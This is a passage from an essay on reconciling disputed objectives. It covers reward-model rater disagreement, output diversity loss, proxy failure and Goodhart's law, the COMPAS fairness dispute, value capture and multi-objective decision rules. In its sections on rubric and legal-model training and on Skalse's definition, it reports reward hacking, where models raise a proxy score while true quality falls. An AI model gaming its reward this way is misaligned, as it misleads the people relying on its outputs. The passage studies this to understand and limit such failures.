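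Some of this disagreement is probably carelessness or indecision. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated some of their judgements three days later without seeing their earlier choices, and they picked the same side in only 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The sample is tiny and comes from a different task, but it suggests that raters can disagree half the time without having very different values. Bradley–Terry fitting is therefore right to treat part of the variation as noise, but wrong to treat all of it that way.

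Summary figures can also hide disagreement about single answers. Jha ranked the six chatbots in MultiPref by the experts' judgements and then by the crowd's, and got the same order both times. With ten chatbots, Jha estimates an 86% chance that at least one would change places. Reward models learn from individual comparisons, so a stable ranking of chatbots is weak evidence that disagreement doesn't affect what they learn, though Jha did not test this directly.

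Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, addressed the question more directly by collecting 25 judgements on each item, for questions with no single right answer. Reward models' scores matched average human ratings less well where the raters disagreed most. Some of that drop is expected because the average of a divided group is harder to estimate. Even so, reward models are least reliable on the questions where the choice of evaluator matters most.

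### Do the answers cover what people want?

Raters can only choose between the answers they see. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose between four answers to each. Two reflected opposite values, such as a religious and a secular reply to someone who is grieving. The third was balanced, and the fourth was the standard reply from one of Meta's models.

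The researchers placed people's choices on two scales from the World Values Survey, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from valuing security to valuing self-expression. People in every country were spread across both scales. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models. Nearly all the answers in English were secular and favoured self-expression, and their range covered only 41% of the human scores. That figure is approximate because an AI judge classified the models' answers, and it had been right 80% to 91% of the time on answers with known labels. But the gap is much too large for the judge's errors alone to explain.

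This matters for training because companies usually ask raters to compare answers from such models. When Zhang and colleagues drew four answers from one model, the set included a traditional answer only 15% of the time on average, and one that emphasised security 30% of the time. Raters who preferred a kind of answer missing from the set could not show it. Asking the model to write four answers that represented diverse values raised these figures to 60% and 53%. Standard training methods could then learn preferences that they had failed to learn from the usual samples. Zhang and colleagues used this approach to collect *Community Alignment*, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons.

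### Where the variety goes

The survey compares finished models with people, so it doesn't show whether training on human preferences caused the gap. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers had published versions from every stage of training. For each prompt in 15 kinds of task, they generated 16 answers and measured how much the answers differed in meaning.

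A version trained to reason step by step lost 62% of the original model's variety while learning to imitate examples written by two other AI systems, and another 4% during preference training (DPO), leaving 34%. The general-purpose version lost 38% through imitation and 23% through DPO, leaving 38% after rounding. Versions that skipped both stages and went straight to reinforcement learning kept 93%. So preference training narrows the answers, but imitating a narrow set of examples can narrow them more. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) found that variety fell at every stage in an older model from the same developers.

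Less variety is sometimes an improvement, because some of the variety comes from wrong answers. On one set of programming problems, Karouzos and colleagues found that the fall in variety was only 38% as large when they counted only correct answers. But removing wrong answers can't justify the loss on questions about contested values, where the reasoning model lost 78% of the original variety.

There is weaker evidence that different companies' models now all give the same answers. Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time and reported that most answers compared it to a river or a weaver. Across 100 open-ended prompts, answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that nobody measured how similar human answers would be, and that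 among pairs of answers expressing different ideas in reply to the same prompt, 20% to 32% also score above 0.8. They found that changing the prompt alone increased variety. But when they repeated the test about time, a river appeared in 80.5% of the answers. Answers to that prompt are clearly concentrated, although nobody knows whether people's answers would be much more varied.

### One model that adapts to its users

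A defender of the single objective can reply that "give each person what suits her" is itself one objective, and that one reward function can favour different answers for different people. The reward already depends on the prompt, which can include details about who is asking. If a student mentions that her family can't afford the fees, her income is no longer hidden context, and a reward model can score the Pell Grant information highly for her and poorly for a richer student. A study-planning chatbot could likewise recommend exam practice to a child from group 1 and music to a child from group 2.

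This seems right in principle, and it removes much of the conflict from everyday uses of chatbots, but current training may not take full advantage of it. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) reports that models trained to follow instructions adapt poorly to new examples of what is wanted. A different training method mostly restored the original model's ability, matching it in 28 of 33 comparisons on written answers and beating it in four. If so, some of the difficulty comes from how companies train their models rather than from having one model for everyone.

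Adapting to users also requires information they may not want to give, and a chatbot that guesses it may rely on stereotypes. If the data omit the raters' characteristics, the reward model cannot learn which answers suit which people.

Adapting a chatbot to each user helps least when one person's answer affects others. Someone who wants instructions for making a weapon has a preference too, and a jailbreak gets the chatbot to adapt to it. People who agree that a chatbot should suit its users may still disagree about which requests it should refuse, and the company can't give each of them a different policy on weapons. The school has the same problem, because its three groups have to share one curriculum.

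## What does a proxy distort when the target is disputed?

Suppose the head teacher stops trying to combine the groups' preferences and tells the staff to raise the average exam mark. Every group can check the figure, and nobody has to discuss weights. A year later the average mark is higher and the school is at E. Groups 1 and 2 prefer E to the school as it was, so only group 3 would say that pursuing the mark had made the school worse.

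The average mark is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that people raise in place of what they care about. *Proxy failure* occurs when raising the proxy lowers what they care about. Most research on proxy failure assumes one true objective, which lets researchers say precisely when a proxy fails. A school with three evaluators can apply the same research to each evaluator's objective, but it may get three different answers about when the average mark fails.

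### Why neglected features fall to their minimum

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who wants a robot to improve the world but can describe only some of what she values. The state of the world is a list of numbers, one for each feature she cares about, and her utility goes up whenever one feature rises and the others stay the same. The robot's proxy goes up with each feature it includes but omits at least one. Resources are limited, and raising any feature uses more of them. Each feature has a minimum value.

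If the robot settles on a state that maximises the proxy, every feature the proxy leaves out must be at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a feature the proxy includes. That would increase the proxy, so the robot can't have reached the maximum.

The argument depends on all the features competing for the same resources. If better teaching raised both marks and curiosity, and curiosity required no extra resources, a school could pursue marks without sacrificing curiosity.

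Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. If none can fall below zero, the best state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. A system that maximises only revenue plus engagement quality ends up with about 7.07 of each and none of the other two, for a total of about 14.1. Any other pair would give the same total, because the model treats all four features alike.

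### Does minimising them do any harm?

A feature at its floor isn't always a loss, since it might be at its floor in the best state too. To rule this out, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add a condition called *compactness*. It requires that, for every level of utility, the set of states that are within the resource limits and have at least that much utility is closed and bounded, even when the floors are ignored. Roughly, nobody can keep going in any direction without running out of resources or dropping below that level of utility. They prove that if compactness holds, maximising an incomplete proxy can make utility arbitrarily low, provided the floor under a neglected feature is low enough.

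The philosopher Sven Neth criticises this condition in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026). In his example there are two features, x and y, which might be happiness and beauty. The possible states satisfy

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, with x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0.

Suppose true utility is x + y, where y is beauty, but the optimiser maximises only x because beauty is hard to measure. It stops when y is 0 and x is about 4.25. Starting from (3, 3), true utility falls from 6 to about 4.25. Starting from (2, 2), it rises from 4 to about 4.25, because y cannot fall below 0 and this limits the loss of beauty. Compactness holds in both cases, so it is not enough to determine whether the proxy does harm.

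It is also too strong, because it rules out every utility function with a lower limit. Suppose we replace x + y with 1 / (1 + e^−(x + y)), which always lies between 0 and 1 but ranks the states in the same order. The optimiser behaves as before and the result ranks just as low, but compactness no longer holds. Whether a proxy fails shouldn't depend on whether utility has a lower limit.

Neth proposes two other conditions:

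- *Minimal Balance*: in every possible state with the highest true utility, some neglected feature is above its floor.
- *Actual Balance*: some neglected feature is above its floor now, and every possible state where that feature is at its floor is worse than the present state.

An optimiser that maximises the proxy misses the best state if Minimal Balance holds, and ends up in a worse state than it started in if Actual Balance holds. When the optimiser starts from (2, 2), only Minimal Balance holds. This matches the outcome, since the optimiser improves on the starting state but falls short of the best one, (3.32, 3.32).

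The new conditions also assume less about utility. Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best, and Actual Balance depends only on how the evaluator ranks states, even if her ranking is incomplete. Actual Balance seems more useful, since people rarely expect a proxy to lead to the best possible state, but they do expect it not to make things worse. Both conditions describe what happens once the optimiser has finished, so they don't show how soon the harm would begin.

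### Three evaluators and one proxy

Neth assumes a single true utility function, but the example extends easily to people who disagree about how much happiness matters compared with beauty. Suppose one evaluator values x + y, a second values 3x + y and a third values 20x + y. The optimiser starts from (3, 3) and first raises x using the resources left unused there. It then gives up only as much y as further increases in x require.

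| State (x, y) | x + y | 3x + y | 20x + y |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3), start | 6.00 | 12.00 | 63.00 |
| (3.58, 3) | 6.58 | 13.75 | 74.70 |
| (3.91, 2.32) | 6.23 | 14.04 | 80.46 |
| (4.25, 0), end | 4.25 | 12.74 | 84.96 |

By the end, the first evaluator is worse off than at the start and the other two are better off. In general, someone who weights x at w and y at 1 gains if 4.25w is more than 3w + 3, or when w is above about 2.4. All three can agree about which states are possible and what the optimiser did, and still disagree about whether the proxy failed.

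Both of Neth's conditions hold for the first evaluator, and neither holds for the third. Only Minimal Balance holds for the second, because she has gained but would have preferred to stop at (3.91, 2.32). An evaluator who gives x a weight of 19 or more thinks the best state has no beauty, so x is a perfect proxy for her.

People who weight x differently can still agree that the proxy has left them worse off, as long as nobody's weight is above 2.4. All three evaluators also gain from the first step, which doesn't reduce beauty. They disagree about the second step, so anyone who wanted to stop the optimiser early would have to decide whose peak to stop at. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can locate in advance the point where optimising a proxy becomes harmful. In this example anyone can calculate that point, but it differs for each evaluator.

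Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, under further assumptions, a person can keep improving things by updating the proxy so that it always includes the features where an extra unit of resources would benefit her most. At (3.58, 3), the first evaluator gains one and a half times as much from a unit spent on y as from one spent on x, so she would change the proxy to y. The second gains twice as much from x as from y, so she would keep the current proxy. Neth objects that someone who could measure all this would hardly need a proxy. Even with those measurements, the two evaluators would want to change the proxy at different times.

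### What happens among the highest scores

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, use statistics to ask how bad proxy failure can get. Goodhart's law, which takes its name from the economist Charles Goodhart, is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Majka and El-Mhamdi write the proxy as

M = G + ξ,

where G is the goal and ξ (xi) is the discrepancy between the goal and the proxy. They represent optimisation by keeping only the cases where M is above some threshold, and then raising the threshold. The outcome depends on how common extreme values are. People's heights have a *light tail*, because nobody is ten times as tall as average. Wealth has a *heavy tail*, because some people are thousands of times richer than average.

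| Tail of the goal | Tail of the discrepancy | Relationship between them | As the threshold rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | Light | Independent | *No Goodhart*: the proxy stays informative and the goal approaches its maximum |
| Light | Light | Independent or related | *Benign*: the correlation fades but the goal keeps rising |
| Light | Heavy | Independent | *Weak*: the goal stays below a level short of its maximum |
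| Light | Heavy | Large discrepancies go with low values of the goal | *Strong*: the goal falls to its minimum |
| Heavy | Heavy | Independent | It depends on the two tails |

The results for cases where the goal and the discrepancy are independent come from earlier work. Majka and El-Mhamdi add cases where the two are related. Their benign result applies to bell-shaped distributions in which the goal varies more than the discrepancy.

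Suppose that exam marks are the sum of learning and luck, which are independent and normally distributed, and that learning has three times the variance of luck. Even among the very highest marks, each extra mark then reflects three quarters of a mark of learning on average. Now suppose that luck has a heavy tail, because a few pupils saw the exam in advance and gained a huge number of marks. These pupils get most of the very highest marks, so raising the threshold for a top mark doesn't select for more learning. If the pupils who gained most from the leak also tend to have learned least, average learning above the threshold falls as the threshold rises.

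In one version of Majka and El-Mhamdi's strong case, doubling a high threshold cuts the expected value of the goal to about a quarter. They constructed a single pair of distributions to get this result, so it shows that strong failure is possible but not how common it is.

Majka and El-Mhamdi don't discuss disagreement about the goal, but their equation implies that people with different goals will find different discrepancies in the same marks, because the discrepancy is M − G. Group 1 wants good exam results, so for its purposes the leaked paper may be the only thing wrong with the marks. For group 2, the marks also leave out breadth. Selecting for high marks could therefore be benign by one group's standard and seriously harmful by the other's.

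### Two recent experiments

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) found that training language models with rubrics, which are lists of criteria for scoring answers, can first raise and then lower a "gold" score meant to reflect true quality. One model was trained on medical questions and tested on a different set of difficult health questions. Its gold score rose with the proxy at first, peaked at 31.2% around step 240 of training, and then declined while the proxy kept rising to 72%. The gap between them widened from 29 to 44 points, so the gold score must have ended at about 28%. That is a small loss, but in a similar experiment with science questions the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

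A proxy can also fail early in training. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model trained on legal questions. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088 while accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33%. On a larger set of 320 questions, the fully trained model missed 141 that it had answered correctly before training and corrected only four earlier mistakes. Its answers were 86 words longer on average, with more citations and more legal jargon.

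Imperfect proxies do not all follow a single pattern. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simple case of a proxy that differs from the true reward by a constant. This proxy still ranks every option correctly, so its error does no harm, however hard it is optimised.

Hardly anybody would dispute that the legal model got worse, because people who disagree about how a lawyer should write still want correct answers. The medical result is a little less secure, because the gold score also relies on somebody's view of a good answer. A doctor who cared more about caution or brevity might put the peak at a different step.

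### When two people's objectives conflict

AI researchers call it *reward hacking* when a system does badly by the true reward because it is optimising an imperfect one. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Two reward functions are *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, that they rank in opposite orders:

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

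where J is a policy's expected total reward. The definition doesn't say which function is the true one. Skalse and colleagues call this symmetry counter-intuitive, but it suits a dispute in which each side thinks that its own objective is the true one.

They prove that almost every pair of different objectives is hackable. The theorem applies to environments with finitely many states and actions, and to rewards that depend only on the current state and action. It also assumes the system can choose from a set of policies containing an *open set*, which roughly means that it can slightly adjust the probability of any action in any state. Under these conditions, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value.

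This is because a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, so each reward function defines one direction of improvement. If two reward functions define different directions, some small change to the policy raises expected reward under one and lowers it under the other. An open set of policies leaves room to make that change. Considering only policies that do nearly as well as possible by the proxy doesn't prevent this, because those policies also contain an open set.

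Skalse and colleagues illustrate their definition with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. We can adapt this to two people who share the house. Ana cares equally about all three rooms, while Ben never uses the kitchen and cares equally about the other two. If the robot can only clean or skip each room, Ana and Ben never rank two plans in opposite orders. But suppose it can also toss a coin, and clean only the attic if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Ana and Ben both score this plan at 0.5. Ana prefers cleaning only the kitchen, which she scores at 1, but Ben prefers the coin toss because he scores a clean kitchen at 0.

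Skalse and colleagues compared a designer's true reward with a proxy for it. If the two functions are instead two people's objectives, it follows that each is a hackable proxy for the other, unless the two people rank every policy alike or one of them doesn't care about anything the system does. This is more than a restatement of their disagreement, because one person's indifference to what the other wants can be enough to create a conflict. In the example, Ben has nothing against a clean kitchen, but he conflicts with someone who wants one because he is indifferent to it.

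The theorem shows that a conflict exists somewhere, but not that an optimiser will run into it. One tiny reversal among infinitely many policies makes a pair of objectives hackable, and Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition may be too strict. They cite an experiment by Alexander Pan and colleagues in which optimising hand-made proxies led to hacking in five of nine settings. If there are finitely many policies, any objective has at least one unhackable partner that isn't equivalent to it and doesn't rate all policies equally. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a minor condition that the original statement of this result had left out. The result is of little help to the school, because any two of its three groups already rank some pair of states in opposite orders.

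Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that the danger grows with the optimiser's ability, and that a very capable system with a fixed objective about outcomes tends to cause a catastrophe. Making the objective safe, they argue, would require designers to supply an impractical amount of information about what they really want. Designers who want different things would first have to decide whose preferences the information should describe.

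### The COMPAS risk score

In 2016, a dispute began over a real proxy, the COMPAS score, which rates defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of committing another crime. COMPAS was then a Northpointe product, and courts in several American states used it. In Broward County, Florida, judges saw the scores when deciding whom to release before trial.

In *Machine Bias* (2016), Julia Angwin and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in the county with whether they reoffended over the next two years. They counted scores of 5 or more as higher risk and a new criminal charge as reoffending. Their published counts give these figures.

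| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share who faced a new charge | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| Share with a higher-risk score, among people with no new charge | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Share with a lower-risk score, among people with a new charge | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Share who faced a new charge, among people with a higher-risk score | 63.0% | 59.1% |

ProPublica focused on the second and third rows. Among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk score. Among those who did, white defendants were much more likely than black defendants to have a lower-risk score. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against black people.

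Northpointe replied with a report by William Dieterich, Christina Mendoza and Tim Brennan, which relied on comparisons like the one in the last row. A judge who sees a higher-risk score wants to know how likely the defendant is to reoffend, and that likelihood was about the same for both groups. They said the gap in error rates was to be expected when one group reoffends more often than the other.

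The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017) that the two sides were asking for things that could not both be true. In any group,

false alarm rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) / v] × (1 − m),

where the false alarm rate is the share of people who don't reoffend but have a higher-risk score. Here p is the share of the group who reoffend, v is the share of higher-risk people who reoffend, and m is the share of reoffenders whom the score misses. If v and m are the same for two groups but p differs, the false alarm rates have to differ too.

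For example, suppose that 60% of people rated higher-risk reoffended in both groups and that the score missed 35% of reoffenders in both. At Broward County's reoffending rates, the false alarm rate would be 46% for black defendants and 28% for white ones. Suppose instead that the score made both kinds of error as often for white defendants as it did for black ones. Then 63% of higher-risk black defendants would reoffend, but only 51% of higher-risk white defendants. A judge who treated defendants with the same score alike would be too harsh on the white defendants.

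Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for scores that give probabilities, in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They require a score to mean the same in each group, so that 70% of the people given a 70% risk reoffend, whichever group they belong to. They also require the two groups to have the same average score among people who go on to reoffend, and the same average score among people who don't. A score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or if both groups reoffend at the same rate.

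Settling the arguments about methods between ProPublica and Northpointe would not have ended their dispute. A defendant who would not have reoffended has good reason to care about the chance of a false alarm, and a judge has good reason to want scores that mean the same for everyone. The theorems show that both demands can be met only if predictions are perfect or the groups reoffend at the same rate. They don't show which demand should give way when neither condition holds.

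### Measurement errors and choices of values

Part of the COMPAS dispute was about measurement. A new charge is a proxy for a new crime. If the police in some places charge black people more readily than white people for the same behaviour, the table exaggerates the difference in reoffending. Researchers can look for evidence of this, for example by asking people in confidence which crimes they have committed. If they found the true rates were equal, the theorems would no longer force a choice between kinds of fairness. But if some difference remained, better data could not decide which kind matters more.

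In *Measurement and Fairness* (2021), Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach use tools from the social sciences to separate such problems. They distinguish a *construct*, which nobody can observe directly, such as a teacher's effectiveness or a defendant's risk, from the procedure that turns it into a number. A procedure is *reliable* if repeating it gives similar results, and *valid* if it measures what it is supposed to measure. To check its validity, researchers first need to say what the construct includes, and people may disagree about that.

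Two examiners may give the same exam essay different marks, which is a problem of reliability. The exam may also reward memory when everybody wanted it to test reasoning, which is a problem of validity. More examiners would help with the first problem, and better questions with the second. But if one group complains that the exam ignores music, and another replies that the school shouldn't spend time on music, they disagree about what a good education is. Whoever designs a better exam would have to side with one of them.

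The philosopher W. B. Gallie called ideas like this *essentially contested concepts* in a 1956 paper of that name. His examples include democracy, art and social justice. Applying one of these terms to something praises it for an achievement with several parts, and people can reasonably disagree about which parts matter most. A country might be called democratic because its citizens can remove their rulers, because they are equal, or because they take part in government. Each side knows that others use the word differently and defends its own use against theirs. What the achievement requires can also change unpredictably as circumstances change.

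One objection is that the two sides may be using one word for two things. Gallie answered that people in such disputes share an original example, which they all admire and claim to follow. That may fit democracy or a religious tradition, but it fits COMPAS less well, since it is hard to find an original fair risk score that both sides admire. Jacobs and Wallach still treat fairness as essentially contested, and regard many arguments between rival formulas as arguments about what fairness is. Giving the formulas separate names, "equal error rates" and "equal meaning", would remove the confusion about words, but the county would still have to decide which one its score should satisfy.

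Not every complaint about a metric reflects a difference in values. It may suit a company that sells a bad test to say that quality is contested, or someone who dislikes a result to call it a measurement error. We can again ask whether the disagreement would survive if everybody had the same information. If group 3 would accept exam teaching once it saw that pupils remembered what they had learned, its objection was at least partly about facts.

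### When people adopt the metric as their value

So far the evaluators have kept their own standards while the proxy rose. In *Value Capture* (2024), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes how they can lose those standards. Someone starts with values that are rich and subtle, or still developing. An institution or a device offers a simpler version, usually a number, and she starts using it to guide her decisions. For example, someone buys a step counter to get healthier and ends up caring about steps, or a scholar who went into research out of curiosity starts choosing topics that will attract citations.

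Nguyen discusses the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder's research on American law schools. Before the magazine *U.S. News & World Report* began ranking them, schools pursued different missions, and applicants had to think about what they wanted from a legal education. Once there was a single list, many applicants assumed they wanted the highest-ranked school that would admit them. Schools that cared about other things then had a strong incentive to pursue the ranking too.

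According to Neth, proxy failure explains why value capture is often bad, because people who maximise a simplified version of their values will often end up worse off by the values they started with. This explanation works only if we keep judging by the original values. Suppose the evaluator who valued x + y watches reports of x for years and comes to value 3x + y. The move from (3, 3) to (4.25, 0) lost 1.75 points by her old standard but gained 0.74 by her new one. If asked afterwards whether the proxy failed, she will sincerely say no. The same difficulty arose when group 3 got used to exam teaching.

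Nguyen objects that someone who adopts an institution's number as her own value lets the institution decide what she should care about, even if she ends up with no less of anything. Institutions need numbers that mean the same to people who know nothing about the local circumstances, so they leave out whatever is hard to understand without that knowledge, and the designers weren't thinking of her life in particular. This loss can be worth it. A surgeon who starts to care about her patients' survival rates may be correcting a mistaken belief that she was doing well. But she can still ask what the rate leaves out, such as whether colleagues improve theirs by turning away the sickest patients, and she will be less likely to ask if the rate has become all she cares about.

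Value capture can also make a disputed objective look like an agreed one. If all three groups at the school came to care only about the average exam mark, their rows in the table would match and E would win every vote. The head teacher could truthfully report that the parents were unanimous, but this would be poor evidence that the mark had been the right objective to begin with, because years of pursuing it had helped to produce the agreement.

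## How can one choose without reducing the aims to one number?

Even if the groups at the school keep their own standards and can't agree on weights, the head teacher still has to pick a curriculum. Suppose her deputy proposes a compromise, C, which mixes some exam teaching with some music, and every group scores it 4.

| | P (present school) | E (more exam teaching) | W (wider curriculum) | C (compromise) |
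|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 6 | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Group 2 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 4 |
| Group 3 | 10 | 0 | 7 | 4 |

Nobody is enthusiastic about C, but it is the only state that no group puts last. Several decision rules would let the head teacher consider C, or require her to choose it, without anyone having to say how many of group 1's points are worth one of group 3's.

### Keeping every undominated option

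Researchers in *multi-objective reinforcement learning* train systems that receive a list of rewards after each action, one for each aim, instead of a single number. Each plan's value is therefore also a list. The system discards the dominated plans, and people choose among the rest.

*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu et al., 2021) contrasts this with how engineers usually work. Suppose a reservoir should generate power and irrigate farms without flooding anyone. An engineer rewards power generation, penalises water shortages and floods, trains the system, and adjusts the weights until its behaviour seems acceptable. She never sees the plans that other weights would have produced, so the one she accepts may be far from the best. She has also decided how to trade power against irrigation and flood risk, which is the government's decision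 to make.

Separate scores also make mistakes easier to understand. Suppose a household robot smashes a vase. With a single objective, its owner can learn only that swerving would have scored 3.451 points lower. Separate scores would show her that swerving would have saved the vase but made a collision with the dog 0.5% more likely, so she could decide whether she agrees with the robot's priorities.

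Hayes and colleagues also compare two studies of a wet clutch, a machine part that should engage quickly and smoothly. The first study trained a controller on one reward that covered both aims, with acceptable results. The second tried several ways of combining the aims and produced some controllers that beat those in the first. This is a good reason to try more than one combination, but it isn't evidence against reducing the aims to a single number, because both studies did that.

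The main objection to the rule is that it can leave several options without choosing between them. At the school, it discards nothing, because all four states are undominated. It also discards less as the number of aims grows. If 1,000 options had random and independent scores on each aim, about 7 would be undominated on average with two aims, 29 with three, 157 with five and 765 with ten. In practice, options that do well on one aim often do well on others, which makes the undominated set smaller, but according to *On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the set can still become too large for a system to learn.

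### What a weighted sum misses

A simpler method would be to find the best option for each possible set of weights and offer people only those winners. But this can leave out options that many people would choose. In an earlier example, two people could have utilities of (10, 0), (0, 10) or (4, 4). If the first person's weight is w and the second's is 1 − w, the totals are

10w, 10(1 − w) and 4.

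Either w or 1 − w is at least a half, so one of the first two totals is always at least 5. No weights select (4, 4), although it is undominated. The same is true of C at the school. Averaged across P, E and W, the three groups' scores are 5.3, 5 and 5.7. These are all above 4, so at least one of the three states beats C whatever the weights are. *gTLO* (2022) gives this limitation as a reason to develop methods that don't rely on weighted sums.

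If people care only about averages, choosing at random can make up for the plans that weighted sums miss. For example, a coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10) gives each person 5 on average. Hayes and colleagues credit Peter Vamplew and others with showing in 2009 that choosing at random among the plans that win under weighted sums can match or beat every other plan's averages.

Averages are enough only for some purposes. A commuter who makes the same trip every day may not mind if it is slow and cheap on some days and fast and expensive on others. A patient who has only one course of treatment would probably object if her doctor picked the medicine at random. The planner who scored each outcome by whoever was worse off chose (4, 4), because the coin toss always leaves someone with 0. If she had scored the toss's average result, (5, 5), she would have chosen the toss.

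*Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues, 2021) defines a set of options for people who care about each separate result. It compares the probabilities of the possible results instead of the averages, and by this test neither the coin toss nor (4, 4) rules out the other.

The school will adopt one curriculum, so separate results seem more relevant than averages. But the school's scores come from the groups' preferences between gambles, so every group would rather have an equal chance of P, E and W than have C for certain. The argument for C therefore has to be about what happens after the draw, when one group will be left with its worst state whichever option is drawn. Harsanyi's critics made the same objection to unanimity about gambles.

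### Minimum levels and strict priorities

Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* that in a weighted sum, a high score for one value can hide a serious violation of another. For example, a chatbot might be so helpful that its total stays high even though it has given dangerous advice. Setting minimum levels for individual values prevents this. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014) explain in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* that a plan that misses any required level ranks below every plan that meets them all, however good it is otherwise.

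If the school requires at least 4 for every group, only C passes. Nobody has to compare the groups' units, because multiplying group 3's scores and its minimum by ten wouldn't change the result.

Guaranteeing one group a minimum score can let a tiny change in its score cause a large loss for another group. Suppose the head teacher guarantees group 2 a score of at least 5 and then does the best she can for group 1. She chooses E, which gives group 1 its maximum of 10. If group 2 then looks at the exam timetable again and lowers its score for E to 4.9, only W meets the guarantee, and group 1 falls from 10 to 0. Above the threshold, the rule gives no weight to even large gains for group 2, so raising its score from 5 to 10 wouldn't justify taking a tenth of a point from group 1. And if the school required 5 for every group, no state would pass, so it would need another rule.

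A strict order of priority without thresholds avoids the jump at 5, but the lower priorities then matter only when options tie exactly on the higher ones, as with the AI system that put obedience first.

Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert prefer a softer rule in *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*. They transform the score for each aim so that further gains count for progressively less and losses count for exponentially more, then combine the results. For the school, a simple rule of this kind would replace each score u with −2^(−u) and add the three numbers.

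| | P | E | W | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | −1.02 | −1.03 | −1.01 | −0.19 |

C wins easily, because every other state gets a zero from at least one group. If group 2 lowers its score for E to 4.9, the total for E changes by only about 0.002. But this rule is a single objective, and it compares points across groups. Smith and colleagues themselves describe putting different aims on suitable scales as an unsolved problem.

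They tested their approach on BreakableBottles, a toy task in which an agent has to do a job without causing unwanted side effects. Their agent solved the task faster than one that first secured a set level of safety and only then tried to perform well, and they report that it was sometimes safer too. This suggests that a soft trade-off can beat a rigid threshold, but the task was very simple, and the comparison wasn't with an ordinary weighted sum.

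An agent with many aims and a strong aversion to losses might never act, since almost every action makes something worse. Smith and colleagues suggest that this paralysis could be useful as a sign that the agent should ask a person.

### Accepting what is good enough

Simon thought that people usually *satisfice* rather than look for the best option. Someone who satisfices sets a minimum level for each aim, looks at the options one at a time, and takes the first that meets every level.

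This takes little effort, and it suits people who know what they could live with but not what trade-offs they would make. However, the head teacher may accept a dominated option. Suppose there is also a better compromise, D, which every group scores at 5. If she considers C first and requires only 4 from each group, she will never discover D. Whoever decides the order of the proposals can therefore influence the result, like the chair who chose the order of the votes. She could avoid dominated options by comparing all the proposals, but that would take much of the effort this method saves.

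The groups may also exaggerate what they need. If group 1 says it can't accept less than 5, C no longer passes. The groups then argue about minimum levels instead of weights. They may find this easier to settle, but a group can still lose the argument.

AI researchers have proposed a related design called a *quantiliser*. It starts with the plans a cautious person might choose and the probability that she would choose each one. It ranks the plans by a proxy and picks at random from, for example, the top 10%, keeping their relative probabilities. No plan is then more than ten times as likely to be chosen as it was for the cautious person, so the expected harm is at most ten times what it would have been if she had chosen herself.

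That limit is useful when people disagree, because it holds for every evaluator's measure of harm, as long as harm can't be negative. But if the cautious person's plans had a one in a thousand chance of causing a disaster, a quantiliser could raise that chance to one in a hundred. Somebody also has to choose the fraction, and a smaller one gives a higher proxy score but a weaker guarantee.

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, give a reason to accept a lower score. They model an AI system whose training guarantees that its values are close to human values by some standard. They identify conditions under which the system would still push expected human value below a catastrophic level as its power to optimise grew. They conclude that designers shouldn't rely only on training before release, and should consider designs such as quantilisers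 that limit how hard a system optimises.

### Stopping when things get worse

Neth suggests "chill optimization", in which people build the best proxy they can, raise it until what they care about starts to fall, and then stop and look for a better proxy. They don't need to measure everything they value, because they only have to notice whether things are getting better or worse.

Evaluators who disagree will notice this at different times. In Neth's example, the optimiser raises happiness, x, at the expense of beauty, y. Suppose it now starts with maximum beauty and no happiness, and the three evaluators weight happiness at 1, 3 and 20.

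| State (x, y) | x + y | 3x + y | 20x + y |
|---|---|---|---|
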